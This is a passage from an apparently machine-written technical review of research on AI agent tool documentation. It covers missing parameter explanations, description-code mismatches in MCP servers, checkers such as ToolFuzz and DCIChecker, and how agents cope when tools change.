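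The two surveys disagree about how often parameters lack an explanation. Hasan and colleagues found this defect in 84.3% of tools, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only 1,285 cases on more than 10,000 servers. Much of the gap is probably due to definitions, since Hasan and colleagues disregarded explanations in the schema. They also marked down short descriptions, whereas Wang and colleagues had a category for clutter, with 2,904 cases. Because Wang and colleagues had the code, they could also look for false statements, which a judge who reads only the documentation cannot reliably detect.

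They then introduced defects on purpose. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or bad on one of the four qualities, and kept the code the same. They gave GPT-4o-mini 100 requests for each type, ranging from "Read file." to a full description of a production fault that included the path of the file to read. The table shows how often the model chose each version.

| Quality | Handled well | Handled badly | Difference in points |
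|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

The rates add up to 89.4%, which suggests that the model was choosing among all eight versions at once. This is probably why each rate is low. A clear statement of function had its largest effect, 14.2 points, on the briefest requests. The effect of completeness grew from 3.6 points on brief requests to 8.3 on detailed ones, presumably because a detailed request gives the model more to match against the tool description.

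The accuracy result needs careful interpretation because GPT-4o-mini could not see the code, so it could not directly check which description was accurate. It must have responded to something in the wording, such as greater precision, and a precise but false description might have worked just as well. The experiment also did not test the most common defect, repeated tool names, because Wang and colleagues gave every tool a random identifier to avoid clashes.

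In a second test, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. With the original descriptions, the model may not have chosen each server 20% of the time, so the improvement could be larger or smaller than it looks. Like the experiments with praise, this test measured which tool the model picked, not whether the user's task succeeded.

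### Which omissions matter

Before running the experiments with 26 office tools described in the previous section, Lu and colleagues examined the tool documentation in 14 datasets, covering 24,955 tools, and identified 17 kinds of information. All 14 datasets included each tool's name and function, and 13 included the names and types of its parameters. Five described the returned values, and four included usage examples. Only two included advice on how to use a tool, and only two stated the conditions under which an agent may call it.

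These last two gaps match the survey of MCP servers, where guidelines and limitations were the components most often missing. They seem worth filling. When Lu and colleagues added calling conditions to the documentation, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 0.75 to 11.25 points in data analysis, email and calendar tasks. When they removed the label showing which area of work a tool belonged to, the success rate fell by 3.75 to 13.75 points in all three.

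The results are less clear for most other kinds of information, because the effects of 12 of the 17 kinds changed direction between models. For instance, removing the marks on optional parameters hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success by 7.5 points. The researchers conclude that developers should adapt documentation to each agent, and they built an optimiser to do it.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. The average change of 6.34 points ignores direction, so random variation between runs raises it. If the direction of every effect were random, three models would agree on about a quarter of the 17 kinds of information, or about four, and they agreed on five. Models may well differ in what they need, but the number of reversals alone is weak evidence that they do.

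Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, ran a simpler experiment with more models. They began with the 1,200 test requests in ToolBench, a benchmark built on public web APIs, and kept the 212 whose tools all still worked. They had a GPT-4-class model complete the documentation, using the tools' actual outputs to make it more accurate. They then removed the descriptions of what the tools do, the descriptions of their parameters, or both. The table shows the percentage of requests that three of the nine models completed, and the last row gives the average for all nine.

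| Model | Complete | No function descriptions | No parameter descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 | 52.9 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Average of nine | 60.0 | 58.0 | 56.1 | 55.1 |

Removing the parameter descriptions lowered scores more than removing the function descriptions for eight of the nine models. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer what a tool does from its parameters, but can't infer which values to send just from knowing what the tool does. With 212 requests, one point is about two requests, so small differences and odd results for a single model mean little. For example, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better with no descriptions than when only the parameter descriptions were removed.

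This appears to conflict with the MCP-Universe results, where purpose plus parameter explanations was among the weaker versions. But the agents there still had the schema, so explaining the parameters again may have added little. In the ToolBench experiment, the researchers removed the descriptions. Parameter information seems to matter a good deal when the model has no other source for it, and much less when it repeats the schema.

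Without either kind of description, the average success rate fell by only about five points. The tool and parameter names remained, and names like `get_weather` and `location` convey a lot. The small drop is still not a reason to skip the descriptions, because GPT-4o judged whether each answer had completed the request, and a model judge may accept a plausible but wrong answer. If missing documentation mostly causes silent failures, this kind of grading will miss some of them.

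### Finding the gaps automatically

A developer who knows a tool well has trouble noticing what its description leaves out. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for these gaps by running an agent until something goes wrong. They distinguish documentation that is underspecified (omits important details), overspecified (makes a tool seem narrower than it is) and ill-specified (does not match the tool).

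ToolFuzz looks for crashes by fuzzing, which means sending a tool large numbers of generated inputs to see which ones cause errors. Ordinary fuzzers produce gibberish that no agent would send, so ToolFuzz first analyses the tool's code for the format it expects. Suppose a map-search tool rejects any query of 100 characters or more, but its description doesn't mention the limit. The fuzzer finds that a very long address causes an error. ToolFuzz then shows the documentation to a model and asks it to call the tool with that address. If the model refuses, the documentation already rules the input out. Otherwise, a model writes a natural request containing the address, and ToolFuzz gives this to the agent. If the tool fails again, the developer has an example of a reasonable request that causes an error the documentation didn't warn about.

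Wrong answers are harder to detect because they cause no error. For these, ToolFuzz writes several versions of the same request, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". It reports a problem only if three checks all fail:

1. The agent sends the tool the same arguments for every version.
2. The tool returns the same results for every version.
3. The agent's answer resembles the one that a model gives without the tool, by majority vote over the versions.

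In this example, the supermarket request returned ten places and the grocery request none. The results differed because the tool's sample code searches for buildings only if the query contains one of a few words, including "supermarket" and "library", and otherwise searches for natural features. The only information in the description was that the tool could locate places, so an agent had no reason to prefer one word to the other.

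The method also found a real case in a widely used tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. When the agent was asked for cancer papers from 2020 that used RNA technology, it sent `cancer RNA technology 2020` and received a paper from 2024. PubMed has a syntax for dates, which the tool accepted but its description did not mention. After the researchers added the syntax to the description, the agent used it and got a paper from November 2020.

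Milev and colleagues inspected all 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz reported as leading to wrong answers. They confirmed 622 and rejected 534, so 46% of the alarms were false. Two simpler methods, in which a model wrote the test requests and judged the answers, found only 11 and 15 genuine cases, with more than 90% false alarms. For crashes, ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests, while the simpler methods found 38 and 42 but needed more than 20,000 requests each.

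To find out whether the failures helped with repairs, the researchers gave them to a model along with the old documentation and asked it to write a better version. As a comparison, GPT-4o rewrote the documentation without seeing any failures. GPT-4o-mini then used the tools on new tasks, with these success rates:

| Tools | Original | Rewritten without failures | Rewritten with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
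| Command-line terminal | 21.53% | 25.38% | 30.42% |
| File management | 22.22% | 30.06% | 33.35% |
| GitHub | 62.60% | 64.50% | 68.75% |

Including the failures raised scores by 3.3 to 5.0 points over rewriting alone. The GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so its gain reflects very few tasks. Giving GPT-4o the source code instead of the failures led to scores of 31.9% on file management but 19.7% on the terminal, which is below the original. At least for these tools, examples of failures helped more than the code.

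### Where omissions come from

Incomplete documentation was a problem long before language-model agents. In *How API Documentation Fails*, Uddin and Robillard (2015) studied ten common documentation problems through two surveys of 323 professional developers in total. The three most severe were ambiguity, incompleteness and incorrectness. The developers often described six of the ten as "blockers", meaning they could stop someone from using an API at all.

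One reason for the gaps is that developers put rules into code and never write them down. Zhong, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on API Parameter Rules*, searched nine widely used Java libraries for rules about parameters, for example that a number must be positive. They found 5,334 parameters with at least one rule. Of these, 86.2% had rules only in the code, 10.3% only in the documentation, and 3.5% in both. A Java programmer who breaks an undocumented rule can open the source code to see what went wrong, but most agents can't.

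Many agent tools are thin wrappers around an existing API, so information can be missing from the API's documentation or left out later, when someone writes the wrapper's description. PubMed's own documentation explains its date syntax, for example, but the wrapper's description omits it. Wang and colleagues attribute the defects they found in their survey to a habit of writing the code first and the description last.

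How a developer can repair an omission depends on its origin. If a wrapper's description leaves out something that the API's manual explains, copying it across may be enough. If a rule exists only in the code, a person or a model has to read the code to find it. When the behaviour belongs to a remote service, the manual and the code may not explain it, and the developer then has to call the tool and look at the result. Copying from a manual is also risky because the manual may not match the code. Zhong and colleagues found rules in both places for 187 parameters, and the two did not match for 79 of them.

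## Inconsistent descriptions: 19,200 tools compared with their code

Agent tools have the same problem as Java libraries, and Shi and colleagues measured it on a large scale. They took 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, the language of almost 40% of working servers, and extracted 19,200 tools. Reading that much code by hand would have taken far too long, so they built a program, DCIChecker, that has a language model compare each tool's description with its code. (The initials stand for "description-code inconsistency".)

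### What counts as a mismatch

Here *D* is the documentation of a single tool and *C* is its code. *F*(*D*) is the set of functions that the text describes, and *F*(*C*) is the set that the code carries out. Likewise, *E*(*D*) is the set of effects on the tool's surroundings that the text discloses, and *E*(*C*) is the set that the code actually has. The tool is inconsistent if

*F*(*D*) ≠ *F*(*C*) or *E*(*C*) ⊈ *E*(*D*).

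To be consistent, a description must cover exactly the functions the code implements and mention every side effect the code has. It is still consistent if it also mentions a side effect the code never has.

Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types and illustrate them all with one imaginary tool for finding files by name.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
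| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy use of resources | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| Change of state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder's permissions to every user, then searches |
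| Data leak | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

Only the overclaimed and misclaimed descriptions are false. The others leave something out or are too vague to be true or false, so a count of inconsistent tools includes some omissions like those in the previous section. Every description leaves out most of what the code does, so counting omissions requires deciding which ones matter. DCIChecker, for example, instructs the model to look for "excessive" use of resources and lets it judge what is excessive.

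### How the checker works

DCIChecker first finds each tool's description. A Python developer usually turns a function into a tool by putting a short marker line above it. The developer can write the description in that line. Otherwise, the software development kit uses the function's docstring, a comment at the top of its code. DCIChecker recognises both arrangements and two others.

DCIChecker then collects the function's code, the code of any functions it calls from the same project, and so on to a depth of three. Without running the tool, it also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions, with their arguments where it can work them out. The depth limit leaves out little of the project's own code, since only 4.7% of the calls at the limit led to further functions in the project. But 43.3% led into external libraries, which DCIChecker doesn't follow.

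Next, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the text, the code and the seven types in two separate prompts. One asks whether the text and code agree, and the other whether they disagree. If both answers give the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. If they differ, even if only on the type of mismatch, a third prompt shows the model both lines of reasoning and asks for a verdict. This third prompt tells the model to examine the text and code itself before deciding whether the alleged fault is significant or "a trivial nitpick".

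To test DCIChecker, Shi and colleagues randomly drew 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Two of the researchers judged every tool, and a third settled disagreements. They found 197 of the 400 inconsistent. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that DCIChecker flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
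|---|---|---|
| Asking only whether text and code agree | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Asking only whether they disagree | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Asking both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The model missed 104 of the 197 inconsistent tools when asked only the first question. When asked the second, it found them all but also flagged 53 consistent tools. Shi and colleagues attribute these errors to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the way a question is framed. The two answers differed for 153 tools, and the reported rates imply that arbitration decided 144 of these correctly.

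The researchers also made 280 artificial mismatches by altering consistent pairs. The first question alone had a recall of 91.79% on these, almost double its recall on real tools. Planted mismatches are apparently much easier to spot than natural ones, so a method that does well on them may do worse in practice. The full method caught at least 38 of the 40 artificial cases of every type except ambiguity, where it caught 26.

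The recall of 97.46% is too optimistic for the whole collection. Half of the test tools were ones that DCIChecker had flagged, whereas in the full collection it flagged 1,907 tools and passed 15,123. It had wrongly passed 5 of the 200 in the sample, or 2.5%. At that rate it missed about 378 tools in the collection, while about 1,831 of the tools it flagged (96%) were truly inconsistent. Recall would then be

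1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%.

Five misses are not much to extrapolate from. Sampling error in that number alone would allow a recall anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

### How common mismatches are

The headline figure of 9.93% is a share of all the tools, including those that DCIChecker couldn't audit because they had no description.

| What Shi and colleagues counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
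| Tools with no description | 2,170 of 19,200 | 11.30% |
| Inconsistent tools, out of all tools | 1,907 of 19,200 | 9.93% |
| Inconsistent tools, out of those audited | 1,907 of 17,030 | 11.20% |
| Servers with at least one inconsistent tool | 775 of 2,214 | 35.00% |

The 11.20% figure is more useful for deciding whether an agent should believe a description it reads. Correcting for the estimated misses and false alarms raises it to about 13%. The missing descriptions may come from the docstring rule, because a developer who writes neither a description nor a docstring publishes a tool with no explanation.

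The mismatches were concentrated on 183 servers, which each had three or more inconsistent tools and together accounted for 1,150 of the 1,907 cases (60.30%). Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on the same server share templates and writing habits, which would spread the same mistake. An agent's risk therefore depends heavily on which servers it connects to, as well as on which tools it calls. The study counted each tool once, regardless of how often agents use it.

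Overclaiming was the most common type, with 35.40% of cases, or about 675 tools (4% of those audited). Shi and colleagues suspect that developers describe features they intend to build. The four types of function mismatch made up 75.2% of cases, and the three types of undisclosed effect made up 24.8%. Each tool was counted only under its main type, so the 24.8% leaves out undisclosed effects in tools counted under a function mismatch.

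The earlier survey *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) seems to agree, but it compared the code of 10,240 servers with their README files and manifests, which describe a whole project and not each tool. In about 13% of the servers, less than 80% of the code's functions matched the description. The survey did not count overclaiming, where the text describes functions that the code lacks. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the survey's method and ran it on their own test tools, it found 90 of the 197 inconsistent ones. DCIChecker found 192, but the comparison favours it, since those 192 were in the sample only because DCIChecker had flagged them.

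In the earlier survey, 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars fell below the 80% line, compared with 24.4% of the 86 servers with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. Popular projects may have more functions than a README covers, but a developer still can't assume that a popular server's description is complete.

### A weather description on a currency tool

One real tool that Shi and colleagues present has a description offering local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. They warn that an agent could choose it for a weather question and get an answer about currencies.

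Suppose a user asks about the weather in Oslo. The tool's description says it reports weather, but its name is `query_exchange_rates` and its parameters are `from_code` and `to_code`. A model that checks the description against these would probably detect the conflict; otherwise it would have to make up two currency codes, which the service would probably reject. The description may do more harm to a user who wants an exchange rate, because a search through a large catalogue could miss the right tool.

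It is also unclear whether any model received the weather text. Glama's *query_exchange_rates*, a page in a public directory of MCP servers, shows the source code of what appears to be the same tool, since the function name, parameters and currency address match. In that code, the marker line contains a correct description in Chinese, and the weather sentence appears only in the docstring, perhaps left over from a copied weather tool. The tool uses a version of FastMCP, a Python framework for MCP servers. According to that version's documentation, an explicit description replaces the docstring, so a model connected to this server would receive the correct text.

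Shi and colleagues may have examined an earlier version of the tool. If DCIChecker instead mistook the docstring for the description, this case is a false alarm. The researchers who checked its results judged extracted pairs of text and code, so they might not have noticed such a mistake. The true precision could therefore be below 96%, though one doubtful case isn't enough to estimate by how much.

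### An approval step that does not exist

Another tool submits orders to the MAX exchange, a trading platform. According to its description, "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution," but the code sends the order to the exchange without asking for approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare an order to sell half of their holdings so they can review it. Given that description, the model could reasonably call the tool to show the user the order before it is placed, but the tool sends the order to the exchange immediately. The failure is silent, and the user may be unable to reverse the sale. The defect does the most damage when the agent relies on the description to act cautiously.

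Kraken, another exchange, has a server that does ask the user to approve each order, using an MCP feature called elicitation. But the server sends no prompt to a client that can't display it. Comparing a description of this step with the server's code therefore isn't enough to tell whether the description is true, because that can also depend on the client.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found a similar missing check in tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The docstring for a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line states that the line must be active, but that check had been disabled in the code. When the researchers called the tool for a suspended line to confirm this, it added 40 GB, drafted a bill for $80 and reported success.

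They then built 1,120 runs in which the line was suspended when the tool added the data. The benchmark's scoring program gave full marks to every run with the defective tool and failed every run with the repaired one. The researchers designed these runs to reach the defect, so the results don't show how often agents would encounter it. But they do show a risk in learning documentation from task success. If the score rewards the wrong behaviour, revising the documentation to raise the score won't necessarily correct it.

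### From mismatch to harm

Shi and colleagues list five possible consequences of a mismatch: failed tasks, unexpected actions, hidden load on a system, loss of privacy, and cover for an attacker. Other mismatches include a PDF converter that is described as local but uploads the file to an outside service, and a database tool that is described as safe but runs any command it receives and saves the changes.

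The evidence for all five consists of cases that the researchers inspected by hand. They did not run the tools against live systems or measure how often mismatches made agents fail. DCIChecker flagged 11.20% of the audited tools, but nobody knows what share of agent tasks go wrong as a result. Some flagged tools probably matter very little. One, described as "Process some data", only inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence, which an agent would seldom need. A rare mismatch in a tool that transfers money could do more damage than hundreds of mismatches in tools like that one.

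### Remedies and their blind spots

Shi and colleagues want developers to update descriptions together with the code, describe only functions that work, and disclose side effects. Model Context Protocol's Python kit already automates part of this by generating the schema from the types the programmer declares in the code, but it has no equivalent for prose descriptions. A docstring can be wrong even though it sits next to the code it describes, as the phone-line tool shows.

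They also suggest that registries check descriptions against code before publishing a tool. That would probably catch the trading tool, but the developer could pass the check by deleting the sentence about approval. The agent would no longer be misled, but the order would still go through without approval, so somebody has to decide whether to fix the text or the code.

Such a check also needs the code, and automated analysis can't always find it. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of 90,200 MCP tools, excluded 10.70% of them as unresolved before examining any code. A hosted server may also run different code from the public copy. If a tool relies on an outside service, the problem may not be visible in the tool's own code. If a weather service switched to wind chill, as in the earlier example, the tool would still fetch the field called "temperature", so its description and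 code would still match, but its answers would be wrong.

Running the tool could reveal that kind of change, but many servers don't run without repairs. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far, in which a team of AI agents repaired servers and made 37,288 of 64,611 testable. The tests also have to trigger the fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues turned each tool's text into precise conditions and checked them by calling the tool. For tau2-bench, they could not test 96 of 180 conditions because no call produced the necessary situation. Their checker also missed most of the defects they planted, usually because a condition covered the defect but none of the checker's calls exposed it.

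Another proposal is to add structured labels for side effects, which software could read more easily than prose. MCP's annotations already mark tools that only read data and tools that may destroy it, but these annotations can be as wrong as the descriptions. A false label may also remove a safeguard, since ChatGPT's chat mode skips the confirmation prompt for tools labelled as read-only, according to FastMCP's documentation.

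Clients can also protect users without trusting the description. A client that asks for confirmation before every order would stop the trading tool from acting alone, and one that blocks unapproved network traffic could stop the PDF converter's upload. Neither measure helps when a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only local ones. The tool doesn't change anything or send data out, so the client has nothing to block, and the user may conclude that a file in the cloud doesn't exist. Overclaiming of this kind is the most common type of mismatch, and it often looks harmless.

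Even a thorough check before publication covers only the version checked, so a registry would have to repeat it for every release.

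## Stale interfaces: what happens when tools are renamed, changed or added

MCP servers release new versions often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The public registry does little to help clients notice these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined a full copy of the registry downloaded in August 2026 and found that none of its 72,606 version records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one.

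A changed tool doesn't necessarily cause an agent to fail. Much depends on whether the documentation changed with it.

### Whether the text changed with the tool

Stripe, a payments company, publishes a changelog for its API. If an agent uses MCP tools that wrap this API, each changelog entry may require a change to a tool.

In March 2025 Stripe replaced its methods for upcoming invoices with one that creates an invoice preview. If the wrapper's developer updates the tool, its schema and its description in the same release, and the client fetches the new list, the model receives only the new tool and errors are unlikely. The model may still call the old name if the developer's instructions mention it or if the model learned it in training, which is a common problem when coding models use programming libraries. Calling the old name produces an error.

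In July 2025 Stripe renamed `delay_days`, the parameter for custom settlement timing. If a wrapper passes arguments straight to Stripe and its documentation still uses the old name, the model sends `delay_days`. If the server rejects unknown parameters, it returns an error. If it ignores them, it accepts the call without changing the timing, and the agent wrongly tells the user that the timing has changed.

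Some changes raise no error, even on a strict server. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of Python's `sum()` function, which became more accurate in a later version, so its results no longer match totals a business has already stored. When a server moves to the new version of Python, a tool that adds up a ledger keeps its name, schema and description, and every call still succeeds.

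Developers may also update only part of the text. In August 2022 Stripe replaced the line-item parameters for creating a checkout session. After a change like this, a developer might regenerate the schema from the code but forget to update an example in the description that uses the old parameters. The model's prompt then contains contradictory instructions. If the model copies the example, its call doesn't fit the schema, and client software can detect the mismatch before sending the call. But if the outdated part is a sentence about something the schema doesn't cover, such as the currency unit of an amount, the resulting mistake produces no error.

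### Old examples, new names and an extra tool

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested three changes of this kind. By interface drift they mean a change to the text the model sees that leaves the tool's function the same. If an interface consists of a description *d*, a schema *s* and a catalogue *T*, drift is a composition of three edits,

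Δ = δ*T* ∘ δ*s* ∘ δ*d*,

each of which alters one part. The researchers could therefore apply the edits separately or together.

The description edit added examples with old field names and some marketing language. The schema edit renamed and reordered parameters. The catalogue edit added a tool whose description overlapped with that of the right one. The tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 300 dialogues from DICE-BENCH, a benchmark in which the model has to assemble a tool call from a conversation among several people.

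| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Drop in dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old field names in examples | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 | 2 |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 | 15 |

The "before" scores all come from the same unchanged interface, yet they differ by up to three dialogues. The first two drops are about that size, so they could be due to chance.

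The result shows that a small model can read a new schema and mostly disregard an old example next to it. It does not show that stale documentation is harmless, because the model always saw the new schema and never had to work from documentation that was wholly out of date. The renamed parameters tested what happens when text and tool change together, and the old examples tested text that is only partly up to date.

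The setting also limits what we can conclude about renaming from the test. Each dialogue originally came with a single tool, so a new parameter name could not lead the model to choose a different tool, as it might in a larger catalogue. In the experiment with two email tools described earlier, renaming a parameter to `recipient_id` made models choose the other tool almost every time.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the damage from the extra tool to poorer tool selection, but their error counts suggest that it mainly made the model worse at producing a complete call. In the main run, 22 dialogues that the model had handled correctly before failed because of drift. In 20 of these the call was invalid or incomplete, and in the other two it contained a wrong value. A complete call to the wrong tool would have passed as valid, so such calls can't account for any of the 22 failures.

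The researchers designed the edits themselves, then compared them with 11 real changelog entries from Stripe and Notion, a maker of workplace software. Six entries matched the description or schema edits, three resembled the addition of a similar tool, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment doesn't cover.

### Checking the call and retrying once

The same researchers built SchemaShield-Lite, a repair layer that needs no further training. A validator checks whether the model's call names an available tool, includes the required fields and has the right structure. Valid calls pass through unchanged. If a call fails, the model receives the conversation, a compact summary of the tool, the faulty call and the specific errors, and gets one attempt to correct it. If the call names no tool, the layer first prompts the model to pick one from the catalogue.

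With all three changes applied, the layer raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the 300 dialogues from 71.7% to 81.3%. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the researchers made heavier changes and added three tools instead of one, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. Most of the gain came from the specific error messages. In separate runs, repeating the prompt raised accuracy only to 72.7% and 61.0%, respectively, and telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tool names raised it only to 75.3% and 62.5%.

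Only part of the gain comes from undoing drift. Even with the original interface, the model had failed 10 of the 29 dialogues and 12 of the 45 leaderboard tasks that the layer corrected. If we count only the corrected failures that drift caused, the layer raised accuracy to 78.0% on the dialogues and 74.5% on the leaderboard tasks. The layer intervened on 16% of the dialogues and 32% of the leaderboard tasks. Its calls increased token use over the original attempts by about a third for the dialogues and almost a half for the leaderboard tasks.

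Results on the leaderboard tasks varied greatly between models:

| Model | After drift | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 86.0% |

Llama-4-Scout often failed to name a tool even when the layer prompted it for one, so the layer couldn't repair 43 calls. Drift lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by only five tasks, from 86.5% to 84.0%, which left little to repair, and the layer's improvement was too small to be statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini is the oldest of the four models, so newer models aren't necessarily less sensitive to drift.

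A validator can't detect a call that is valid but wrong, such as one that refunds 500 dollars instead of 50. Such calls were rare among the failures that drift caused, but more common among all the wrong calls after drift, which include those on tasks the model couldn't do even before drift. The validator missed 22 of 85 wrong calls in the dialogues and 11 of 84 on the leaderboard tasks.

The validator also needs a current schema. If the client holds an old copy of Stripe's settlement tool, the validator approves `delay_days` and the server rejects it. The model may then learn the new name from the server's error message, but the validator rejects the corrected call because the new name isn't in the old schema.

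### When only the tool changes

There is little direct evidence on how agents cope with wholly outdated documentation, and the clearest test is already old. In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models the documentation and three worked examples for a set of APIs. They had GPT-4 change the APIs' names, parameters and response formats on the server but left the prompt unchanged. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on the easier half of the questions for two different sets of changes.

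| Model | Unchanged server | First set of changes | Second set of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.4 | 52.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on the old APIs | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained with ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |

The researchers' remedy, ToolEVO, gave the model the old documentation during training but had it work with a server that had the first set of changes. The model explored many sequences of calls and then learned from the successful ones. The second set of changes was new to every model, so it is the fairer comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning on the old APIs scored best on the unchanged server, but its scores collapsed on the other two, apparently because it taught the model to trust the text in its prompt.

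Claude lost only five points on these questions, though it lost 13 on the harder ones, falling from 45.3% to 32.1%. The conditions made recovery easier, because when a model called an outdated API, the server replied that it had been withdrawn and recommended the new one. A model would have less to work with if the server returned only "unknown parameter" or no error message at all. The experiment also included few truly silent changes. The closest were changes to response formats, which hurt performance much less than changes to names or parameters, but the information in those responses was still correct.

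The best available evidence on silent changes comes from simulated faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced faults while agents were partway through tasks such as booking travel or managing files. It tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a tool rejected a call as though a parameter had been renamed, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.2% of trials. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly, so some of the apparent detections may have been luck. Instructing one pair of Claude models to check every result hardly changed detection.

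These faults differ from real changes in two ways. The renamed parameter caused only one rejection, after which the old call worked again, so agents could recover more easily than they could from a real rename. The wrong value also appeared only once. If a tool permanently switched units, all its results would be wrong in the same way, and an agent would have no correct result from the tool to compare them with. Withdrawing a tool did the most damage. Agents then reached the same final state as in a run without faults in 39.9% of trials, whereas two runs without faults reached the same final state 63.3% of the time.

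It is also unclear how often tools change while their documentation stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers for eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although the servers' recorded versions stayed the same. Three of these reported weather or air quality, so their responses were expected to change. A fourth recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers grew less like the original ones over time for no identified reason. The other three changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation brought in a different version of an underlying library. These results don't show that stale documentation caused any agent to fail, but the new error messages could still matter because agents depend on such messages to correct their calls.

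### Benchmarks in which the tools change

Several groups built benchmarks in 2026 to test how agents cope with changing tools. Liu and colleagues took 123 MCP servers with 1,272 tools and had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code as a developer might. In each round, Claude made one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding, merging or deleting tools, changing their parameters or rewording their descriptions. Agents attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five, always with up-to-date tool descriptions. A DeepSeek model rated how well they fulfilled each task on a scale of 1 to 10.

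| Model | Original servers | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |

Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96, followed by merging tools (0.90) and rewording a tool's description (0.81). Deleting a tool lowered them by only 0.13. Errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, while errors in call format and tool choice rose only slightly.

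One task asked for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description of one parameter, the agent searched by city name and found all the trains. The revised description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked up the codes first, searched between just two stations, and missed trains from the others. The revised description was accurate and the call succeeded, but the user got an incomplete list with no indication that trains were missing.

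The benchmark probably exaggerates the harm, though. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept those they judged solvable there, which puts any other version at a disadvantage. In their own check on real servers, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on historical ones, so it did better after the real changes, yet they present the gap as confirmation that server changes hurt agents. The lower scores may come from running a task on any version of a server other than the one it was written for.

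Other benchmarks cover different kinds of change. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents an online shop or an airline's booking system as a graph of data, tools and schemas, so that adding or removing one element also updates everything that depends on it. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) changes the set of tools, requires agents to search for them, and tests whether agents adapt to more efficient ones. *ToolDriftBench* (Paidi and Bonagiri) deals with out-of-date tool indexes, so it is more relevant to stale text. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen and colleagues) summarises such tests as adding, renaming and removing tools, revising parameters, and measuring how far task success falls.

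### Revising descriptions as tools change

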